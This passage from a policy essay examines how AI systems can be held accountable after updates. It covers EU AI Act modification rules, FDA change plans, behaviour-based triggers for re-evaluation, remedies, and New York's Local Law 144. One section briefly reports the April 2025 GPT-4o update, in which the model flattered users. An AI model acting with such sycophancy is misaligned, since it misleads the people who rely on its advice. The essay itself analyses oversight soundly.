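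CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys software to rank job applicants. If the retailer also starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the result is likely to be a substantial modification. Other cases are less clear:

- The retailer applies the software to all its vacancies instead of only entry-level jobs.
- It retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications, and the results shift slightly between demographic groups.
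- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using controls that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model, which significantly changes the software's accuracy.

The third case closely resembles the manager's decision on 15 June. If lowering the cut-off counts as a substantial modification, the city becomes the provider of the modified system, with all a provider's duties. If not, the city can send many more people for checks without a new conformity assessment. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a European Union amendment, makes the first outcome easier to manage by obliging the original provider to give the new one the necessary documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing.

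CERRE suggests that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and don't require a new review, as European regulators have done for medical software. It also proposes sorting changes by whether they occur in the model, the wider system, its safeguards or the organisation, including its human oversight. This would help with the benefits model, because an official who looked only for software changes would not notice that officers had stopped reading the files.

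Even with clearer lists, providers would usually still be the ones applying them. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including public benefits, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It therefore decides which changes it foresaw, whether a new change goes beyond them, and whether the new version passes. An authority can challenge these decisions afterwards, but only if it learns that the system changed.

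### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to monitor a system after they sell it. They must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life and check that it still meets the requirements. The Act says the purpose of this monitoring is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

Monitoring results could trigger a new review when they cross a threshold, but the Act sets no figures. The provider writes the monitoring plan and chooses what to measure. It also depends on the city, as deployer, for the results of checks, so their contract should state which results the city will share and which values will require a review.

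Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission can no longer impose a standard template for monitoring plans. It must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Union justified the change by saying that providers could then adapt monitoring to their own organisations. However, regulators will find it harder to compare plans if each provider measures something different.

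Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A model that unlawfully discriminated against single parents might therefore cause a serious incident, but a payment lost through a procedure that was clumsy yet lawful might not.

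The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents* gives the normal limit as 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73*, a compliance guide, gives shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*.

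These deadlines are useful once somebody has recognised an incident. But discrimination is rarely visible in a single case, so the city should commit to telling the provider at once about any pattern that emerges from the ombudsman's reporting scheme.

### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as public benefits and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

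The postponement covers three sections of the Act, none of which contains the articles on conformity assessment, monitoring and incident reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats monitoring and incident reporting as having applied to some products since 2 August 2026. A provider could reasonably object that one of the postponed sections contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is difficult to say which systems the other articles cover.

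A system already on the market or in use when the duties begin comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to delay improvements, which could bring the whole system under the Act. For systems intended for public authorities, the amendment says providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing has changed. The benefits model could therefore remain outside these duties until that date if the city started using it before December 2027.

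### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers have a plan for future changes approved together with the device. Congress explicitly gave the agency this power in December 2022. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, called a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again. FDA guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts.

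The manufacturer first describes the permitted changes, which should be specific enough to test and must not alter the device's intended use. Retraining the model on images from another type of scanner could qualify, but "improve the model" would be too vague.

The manufacturer then explains in the plan how it will develop and test each change. This protocol covers data collection, retraining, performance tests with their pass marks, and how users will receive the update. If a new version fails these tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

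In the last part, the manufacturer assesses the effects of the changes. It compares the device with and without each change, sets out the benefits and risks, and explains how the tests will control those risks. It must also consider how the changes could affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

A city could use the same method in its contract for the benefits model. The plan might allow the provider to retrain the model every three months on randomly checked applications, but not to add inputs or use the scores for another benefit. Each version would go through a silent run on 2,000 applications. The provider could release it only if it wrongly flagged at most 70 in 1,000 applicants and wrongly flagged single parents no more than 1.25 times as often as others. The city would get two weeks' notice and keep the previous version available. Any other change would need a full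 review.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future changes. The authorisation shows that a regulator can agree to such a plan, but not that the later updates were safe. An update under a plan needs no new application, so the FDA makes no new public decision. Outsiders can therefore find the plans more easily than they can learn how often manufacturers have used them or with what results. A city that adopts the method should publish the test results for every version.

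A plan for one device can also leave out its effects on others. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk, a second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm after the operation. The provider of the first system retrains it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The risk scores now have a different meaning, so the alarm system may perform worse even though it has not changed. Patients face a different risk, although none of the systems has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. The hospital is best placed to notice this, so it should hold its own review whenever a system that supplies scores to others changes.

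### Yearly assessments of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, the companies that run them must assess the risks of their services at least once a year, and also before they introduce any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children.

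TikTok Lite was an early test of the second rule. TikTok launched the app in France and Spain in spring 2024, rewarding people with points for watching videos and inviting friends. The European Commission opened proceedings that April because it suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand, including addiction among children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

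The case suggests that requiring a review before launch can be effective if a regulator notices the launch and acts quickly. But a rewards programme is easy to notice, while a change to the model that recommends videos might have a larger effect without adding any visible feature. The company also makes the first judgement about whether a change's impact is critical. The yearly assessment should cover such changes, though it may come months after them.

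Under Article 37, each company must also pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor recommends improvements, and the company has a month to adopt a report explaining what it will do or why it disagrees. The company must publish the risk assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report.

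This schedule delays publication. The first companies had to complete their risk assessments by the end of August 2023, but the public didn't see most of them until November 2024. By then, the companies had been changing the assessed services for over a year. The audits are useful for checking whether a company followed its procedures, but much less useful for learning what an algorithm does now.

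The cycle has become more important for AI since the Digital Omnibus. When an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, the platform's risk assessment, risk-reduction measures and audit are the "first point of entry" for assessing the AI system. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

### Triggers based on behaviour

Abraham and Bucknall argue that terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" give companies too much freedom to decide when to disclose or re-evaluate an update. They propose three triggers for language models that companies serve online, with stricter requirements for more serious changes.

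| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in which harmful requests the model refuses, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation under the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and possibly a reconsideration of who counts as the provider |
| Drift | A measurable change in the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Updated documentation |
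| Component | A change to a part around the model, such as the system prompt, a safety filter, its tools or the way the company routes requests | A logged disclosure within a fixed period |

The component trigger covers important changes that a threshold based on computing power can miss. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models include an indicative threshold of this kind, but as Abraham and Bucknall point out, it mainly concerns further training. Rewriting a system prompt requires no training. Voluntary disclosure is also inconsistent. Eight of the nine companies they examined keep public release notes, but only two of them flag changes relevant to safety.

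The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows why the choice of tests matters. OpenAI's required tests didn't measure flattery, so a capability trigger based on them would probably not have led to a re-evaluation. A drift trigger might have caught the flattery if enough of the prompts had asked for personal advice, but it would only have required OpenAI to update the documentation, which seems too weak for such a dangerous fault. The component trigger would have applied when OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, but by then the company was already repairing the damage.

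Abraham and Bucknall present any thresholds as illustrations and don't try to settle which behaviours matter or how much drift is acceptable. Somebody would have to make those choices before a regulator could use the proposal, and people affected by the system should have a say in them. No one has used real updates to show how often the triggers would apply or how many harmful changes they would miss.

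For the benefits model, the list of components would also have to include the cut-off, the payment rule and the officers' instructions. The city could then set different requirements for different changes. A new font on the letter might need only a log entry, while a lower cut-off would need a silent run and a review by the applicant panel.

### Gaming the triggers

Any threshold gives a company a reason to stay just below it. A provider could also optimise its model for the reference tests. As with an auditor's questions, changing the tests or keeping some of them secret would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

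A company can also game rules that tie a review to an event or a date. It can describe so many future changes in its first assessment that hardly anything counts as unforeseen. It can call a new model "maintenance", or release it just after the yearly review. The rules can prevent some of this. A change should count as foreseen only if the plan specified both the change and a test for it. The ombudsman, rather than the provider, could decide whether a doubtful change needs a review. The council could also order one unannounced review a year.

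Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to object to these measures because of compliance costs, greater exposure to audits and lost flexibility, but point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. Such duties can therefore coexist with new technology. They may not be justified for every chatbot or office tool, so the strictest reviews should be for systems that can cause serious harm.

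### Small changes that add up

A provider might avoid review without intending to, by making many small improvements. The May version wrongly flagged 61 in 1,000 applicants in its silent run. Suppose the city requires a review when a change raises this figure by more than 10. The provider then releases six updates, each raising it by 5. None requires a review, but the model now wrongly flags 91 in 1,000, more than the 90 at which the city had agreed to stop using it.

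The remedy is to compare each version with the last one that was fully assessed, instead of the one just before it. The third update would then count as an increase of 15 and lead to a review. The FDA's requirement to assess the combined effect of planned changes serves a similar purpose.

The comparison still misses small changes spread across different parts of the process. The provider might raise the scores slightly, a manager might lower the cut-off a little, and officers might give applicants three fewer days to reply. Each change could look harmless to the person responsible for it. The city should therefore also hold a full review after a set number of changes, such as every fifth entry in the log. Five is an arbitrary number, but the rule would ensure that somebody looks at the changes together.

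### Urgent repairs

The most serious objection to compulsory reviews is that they can prolong harm. Suppose officers discover on 3 April that the retrained version treats child allowance as undeclared income. If the provider had to wait four weeks for a full review before fixing the error, the city would go on demanding explanations from families who had done nothing wrong. Similarly, if OpenAI had needed permission to change the system prompt, the flattering version of GPT-4o would have stayed in use longer.

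Under Abraham and Bucknall's proposal, the change to the system prompt would have required only a disclosure within a fixed period, so OpenAI could have made the change before disclosing it. Even when the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, manufacturers don't have to repeat every test. As CERRE explains, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules allows them to reuse tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect.

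For the benefits model, the city could let one senior official approve an urgent repair on the same day. The official would record the fault, the people it affects and the repair's expected result, and the provider would run the repaired model on the stored applications before releasing it. The approval would expire after 30 days unless a full review confirmed it. Without an expiry date, the city could easily postpone the review once the immediate problem was fixed.

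The later review is necessary because a repair can harm groups that the original fault didn't affect, as Amsterdam's reweighting of Smart Check did. The reviewers should therefore examine those groups.

Restoring the previous version is often safer than installing a new one, since the city already has test results for the old one. Sometimes the city can stop the checks until the provider has found the fault.

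A provider could abuse the fast track by describing every update as urgent. The city can limit the fast track to changes that correct a documented fault, and it can report each use to the council. If the provider needs six urgent repairs in a year, the council has good reason to question the quality of the provider's testing.

A quick repair can also destroy evidence. After reporting a serious incident under Article 73, a provider must investigate it and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider should therefore save a copy of the faulty version, with its settings and logs, before installing the repair.

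## Who can order a correction, and what happens to past decisions

Suppose the provider's unannounced update of 1 October makes the benefits model flag many people whose wages are irregular but correctly declared. The ombudsman notices the pattern in February, after the new version has scored 2,900 applications. The ombudsman can publish the finding and recommend a remedy, but can't force the provider to repair the model or the city to reassess those applications.

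### Why findings need a forum with power

Acting on a finding costs money and can be embarrassing, so an organisation may well ignore one if it is free to. It may also avoid looking for problems because, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, a company can be liable for failing to act on a danger it knew about. A forum therefore needs the power to demand tests and records as well as to order a remedy.

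Courts can order corrections and revisit past decisions, but they mostly deal with harm to individuals. Metcalf and colleagues give the example of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after using facial recognition. Williams could sue because he had been harmed himself, but US law offered no way to demand that anyone discard biased training data. An individual case can still change policy. When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, it agreed to limit how its police use facial recognition and to audit earlier cases in which they had used it to get an arrest warrant.

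An applicant who wins an appeal against the benefits office will usually get their own payment, but the model will stay the same. The council can change or stop the model but doesn't normally rule on individual claims. The people affected by the October update need both the appeals body and the council, and the two bodies should share their findings with each other.

### The possible orders

| Order | Who can usually give it | Records it needs |
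|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | The provider, or the city if its contract allows | A stored copy, its settings and its test results |
| Suspend use | The city, its council, a court or a regulator | When the fault began, and how well the replacement procedure works |
| Let approval lapse | Whoever gave the approval, by setting an end date | The date and result of the last full review |
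| Delete a model | A court, or a regulator with that power | Which data went into which version, and who has copies |
| Reopen past decisions | The city, an appeals body or a court | The version, score, cut-off and data behind each decision |
| Compensate | The city or a court | What each person lost, and why |

Restoring an earlier version is quick if a usable one exists. The provider had promised to keep the January version available until 1 December, but that version wrongly flagged single parents too often. The provider had not promised to keep the May version, because nobody at the city knew that the October version had replaced it. The city can go back to the May version only if an independent custodian has a copy or the provider kept one.

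A city can suspend a model without having an old version to return to, but it needs another way to do the work, such as the caseworkers' procedure that Amsterdam went back to. A city without trained screeners might have to choose between paying every claim unchecked and letting applications pile up, which could do more harm than the model.

If approval lapses automatically, the city has to justify keeping the system, so critics don't have to justify stopping it. New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, works partly this way. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that an employer may not keep using a tool once its latest bias audit is more than a year old. But the employer needs only a recent audit, whatever the result. A lapse rule also fails if nobody checks the dates, or if the council renews every approval without discussion.

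An order to delete a model is the hardest to reverse. It suits a model built from data the company should never have collected, because the company could later bring back a suspended model. The company must be able to trace the data through every version and copy of the model, or it may delete one file and keep using another. Deletion can also destroy evidence that applicants need for an appeal. A court could prevent this by having a custodian keep one sealed copy that nobody may use for new decisions.

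Reopening past decisions is the order most likely to reach people who never complained. It fails when the city can't tell which people the faulty version scored, or when its files list people who gave up only as "withdrawn". The city should itself write to people who never complained, since they may not know they have anything to appeal.

Compensation is simplest when the fault is a clear rule. In 2023, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law, settled a case against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected older applicants. The Commission said the company had rejected more than 200 people because of their age, and the company agreed to pay $365,000. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for recording evidence behind automated decisions, cites the case as proof that existing federal discrimination laws cover AI hiring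 tools. Compensation is more difficult for the benefits model, because some of the people it flagged after October would also have faced a check under the May version. Many losses will also be too small to justify a lawsuit, so the city should pay standard amounts for common ones, such as a late-rent charge.

### The deployer answers for a model it cannot change

The council can question the city about the October update, but the city didn't make it. Facchini argues that accountability depends on a rarely stated assumption that whoever explains a system also controls when it changes. This assumption is false for a city that buys its model. Requiring the city to monitor the model would give the job to an organisation that can't change the model or see when somebody else does.

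The provider may owe applicants nothing. In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a barrier to accountability that she called "ownership without liability", in which software companies keep the rights to their products but use standard terms to disclaim responsibility for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* revisits this barrier for machine learning. If the city blames the provider, the provider can point to the terms the city accepted.

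A contract is the fastest way to close the gap. The city could require the provider to announce every change, keep each version for as long as applicants can appeal, restore an earlier one within a day, and pay for rechecking cases if an unannounced update caused errors. But a small city may not have the bargaining power to get these terms. Applicants usually can't enforce the contract themselves because they aren't parties to it, so they depend on the city being willing to confront the provider.

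Legal duties on providers protect customers who can't negotiate. Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell deployers. Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think a system presents a serious enough risk must suspend it and inform the provider and the authority. These duties will not apply to benefits models until December 2027. They also depend on somebody having reason to suspect a fault, which is less likely when the provider updates a system without telling deployers.

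Shared liability gives affected people someone to claim from even when they can't work out who was at fault. Under European data protection law, if several organisations are responsible for the same damage from unlawful processing, a court can order any of them to pay all of it, and that organisation can then recover the others' shares. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and manufacturers can be liable under it for defects that their updates introduce. But it covers only injury, property damage and lost data, so a family whose benefit arrived late could not use it to recover a late-rent charge.

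American courts are still working out how far a seller's liability goes. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant, Derek Mobley, pursue a discrimination claim against the hiring software company Workday on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether Workday was liable. If such claims succeed, sellers will have a stronger reason to test their updates.

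For the benefits model, applicants should be able to claim from the city, which they already deal with, and the city should be able to recover the money from the provider. Someone who has missed their rent then doesn't have to find out which company retrained the model. The contract is still necessary, because a lawsuit may take years and the city has to restore the May version this week.

### Appeals after the model has changed

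Suppose an applicant appeals in March against a check made in November, and the provider repaired the model in between. An appeals officer can decide from the papers alone whether the applicant was entitled to the benefit. But if the applicant says the model treated them unfairly, the officer has to examine the version that scored them. Running the application through the repaired version would show only that the model no longer flags people like them, which could make a justified complaint look mistaken.

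The city needs the old version most when it looks for other people in the same position. It could run all 2,900 applications through both the October and May versions, using the data and cut-off that applied at the time.

| | October version flagged | October version did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| May version flags | 530 | 20 |
| May version does not flag | 50 | 2,300 |

The 50 people in the bottom left faced a check only because of the update, so the city should reopen their cases first. It couldn't identify them without a copy of the October version or its saved scores. If it lacked the May version, it would have to review all 580 people whom the October version flagged. The 20 people in the top right escaped a check because of the update. The mistake wasn't theirs, so the city should leave them alone unless it has another reason to doubt their applications.

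The comparison also requires the original data. If an official has corrected an applicant's income record since November, running the old model on the new record will give a different score. *Pramana* argues that applicants and auditors need evidence of what the system asserted about each person and which source it relied on. Otherwise, an investigator has to reconstruct each score from logs. *Pramana* proposes that software create this evidence automatically, but a saved score, a copy of the inputs and the log entry number would be enough for the benefits office.

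*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes something similar for US government agencies, which reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact. Each agency would keep a dossier on the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of every system behind its decisions, and courts would treat the dossier as part of the official record. If an update effectively amended the rule that the system applied, the agency would have to go through a new legal procedure. An appeal could then challenge the update as well as the decision.

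A better version of the system doesn't always justify reopening old cases. If the council raises the cut-off next year to check fewer people, everyone checked under the old cut-off was still treated according to a lawful policy. A fairer test for reopening a case is whether the version in use failed a standard that applied at the time, such as the 1.25 limit for single parents.

### When an update makes advice wrong

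A changed model can also harm people who never appeal. "Algorithmic recourse" is researchers' term for advice to rejected applicants on what they could change to succeed next time. The advice is based on the model that rejected them, but a different model may evaluate their next application.

In an invented example, a lender approves applicants who score at least 60. The score is twice the applicant's monthly income in hundreds of euros, minus their debt in thousands. An applicant who earns €3,000 a month and owes €8,000 scores 60 − 8 = 52. The lender rejects them and advises them to earn €400 more a month, which would raise their score to 60. The applicant takes a year to find a job that pays that much. By then, the lender has retrained the model, which now subtracts 1.5 points for every €1,000 of debt. The applicant scores 68 − 12 = 56, and the lender rejects them again.

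The advice was fragile because it asked for the smallest change that would work, which put the applicant right at the cut-off. If they had earned €600 more, they would have scored 72 − 12 = 60 and got the loan. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020), by Kaivalya Rawal, Ece Kamar and Himabindu Lakkaraju, showed that advice can stop working when developers retrain a model on data from a later period or another place, or on corrected data. It also proved a trade-off between how little the advice asks of people and how likely it is to still work after an update.

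In 2021, Sohini Upadhyay, Shalmali Joshi and Lakkaraju proposed a method that looks for advice that would still work after the worst update within an assumed range. This helps only if the real update stays within that range, and every applicant has to do more, even if their lender never changes the model. It seems fairer for the lender to bear the risk. The lender could promise that anyone who follows its advice within a year will get the loan if either the old or the new version approves them. It would have to keep the old version, and it might make some loans that the new version correctly rates as risky. A lender unwilling to accept this should say that its advice may expire.

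### Local Law 144 as a test of enforcement

Employers covered by Local Law 144 must commission a yearly audit, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates about the tool ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In Gerchick and colleagues' example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

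For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether its use meets these conditions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one would need an audit. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether anyone has broken the law.

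The law also places its duties only on employers, although most of them lease their tools. New York City can regulate employers within its borders, but not developers based elsewhere. The employer and its auditor typically lack direct access to the developer's training data and the model's inner workings. Publishing an audit may expose an employer to a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year.

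By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies. Some employers and auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers could verify their data. An applicant rejected in the first year might therefore be unable to find the audit that applied at the time. The researchers recommend a central archive, which would also make missing audits easier to spot.

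The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

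It is unclear how much of this was due to the law itself. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on bias audits, report that the Comptroller found that the law does allow proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. The department said that it had no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. This defence is weak because most test complaints were misdirected.

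The Comptroller could only make recommendations. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 in full and one in part, but declined to research why it received so few complaints. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained more staff, more money and a data analysis division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. These changes may improve enforcement, but the published audits can't show whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring. Employers chose whether to publish their audits, so the tools with published audits may be better than the rest.

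### The Rite Aid order

Sam Levine, the New York department's new commissioner, announced a much stronger order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023, when he led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC had accused the company of using facial recognition carelessly in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020. The software was meant to spot suspected shoplifters, but it produced thousands of false matches. In response to these matches, employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. False matches were more common in stores in Black and Asian communities than in stores in white communities.

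According to the complaint, Rite Aid had not asked its suppliers whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, and it did not track false matches. The settlement banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. For the images, HIPAA Journal reports that the company had 45 days to delete its own copies and 60 days to instruct third parties.

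The FTC's order also imposed continuing duties on Rite Aid. The company could use a different biometric security system only if it had a programme to monitor the risks, and had to stop using the system if it couldn't control them. It had to tell people when it added them to a database or acted against them because of a match, and answer their complaints in writing. Its chief executive had to certify compliance every year. The order covered systems that analyse biometric data "notwithstanding any assistance by a human being", so Rite Aid couldn't avoid these duties by arguing that an employee made the final decision. An employer can avoid duties under Local Law 144 that way.

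The order did much less for people the company had already harmed. It came three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the software, and the FTC announced no compensation for customers whom employees had wrongly accused. A continuing duty is also only useful if the forum checks compliance, and the FTC said Rite Aid had violated a 2010 data security order.

A federal judge entered the order in February 2024, while Rite Aid was going through bankruptcy. The company filed for bankruptcy again in May 2025 and closed its last stores that October. The five-year ban now has no stores to apply to, so the case can't show whether the yearly certificates and monitoring would have worked.

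The FTC has also become less willing to restrict AI. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the FTC to review its past orders. The FTC then cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, saying that the order unduly burdened innovation and that the original complaint did not meet the legal requirements. The Rytr case concerned a tool that people might misuse, whereas the Rite Aid complaint described harm that had already happened. Still, the cancellation shows that a company's continuing duties can end because the regulator changes its mind.

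### When stopping a system does harm

Strong powers to stop a model are attractive because delay benefits the provider and harms the people affected. But suspension can hurt people too if the procedure that replaces the model is worse. Suppose officers wrongly flag 90 in 1,000 applicants when they screen without the model. The table compares the council's options for the next 2,000 applications, 100 of them from people with irregular wages.

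| Option | Wrongly flagged, irregular wages | Wrongly flagged, everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the October version | 30 | 110 | 140 |
| Suspend the model and use officers | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Restore the May version | 6 | 116 | 122 |
| Use officers only for irregular wages | 9 | 110 | 119 |

A complete suspension would spare 21 people with irregular wages but wrongly flag 61 others. Suspension might still be right if the fault were unlawful discrimination, since a court wouldn't accept a benefit to the majority as an excuse. The last option has the lowest total, but it assumes that the October update has no other faults. Restoring the May version is safer because the city has tested it.

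In February, the council wouldn't have these figures and would know from the ombudsman only that something was probably wrong. It should therefore be able to suspend a system at once on limited evidence, but only for a few weeks, while an auditor measures the fault and the replacement's performance. A longer ban should require stronger evidence. Rite Aid's five-year ban was easy to justify by this standard because the company was accused of never having measured whether its system worked.

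Harsh penalties can also discourage providers from reporting their own mistakes. If a provider expects to lose its contract whenever it admits a fault, it will prefer to fix faults without telling the council. The council could promise to treat the provider more leniently for faults it reports within a week and more harshly for faults it conceals. Applicants should get the same compensation in both cases.

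### What an independent forum costs

A forum needs people who understand the system, and they are expensive. Caputo describes how hard it is for generalists to oversee experts, quoting Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." More procedure doesn't necessarily help. The US government took three years and processed 700,000 public comments to change one number in an air pollution standard.

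Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI systems. One audit can support thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases. However, someone has to judge whether the audit was any good. In New York, a court that relied on the department's review would have missed most of the potential problems the Comptroller found. The savings are real only if a second body sometimes repeats the audit.

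Agencies may also leave available expertise unused. The Comptroller found that the New York department hadn't consulted the city's technology office when it reviewed the audits. Doing so would probably have cost much less than building a new team. Smaller cities could share an auditor and a technical adviser, while each council kept the power to stop its own system.

Independence matters because a forum may have to rule against its own government. The city's welfare department shouldn't decide whether its own model was lawful, and the mayor shouldn't be able to dismiss the ombudsman for saying it wasn't. In the United States, such protection became weaker in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ended a 90-year-old rule that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. An agency whose leaders the president can dismiss is less likely to stop a system the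 president wants to keep, though supporters of the change can argue that voters now know whom to blame for an agency's decisions.
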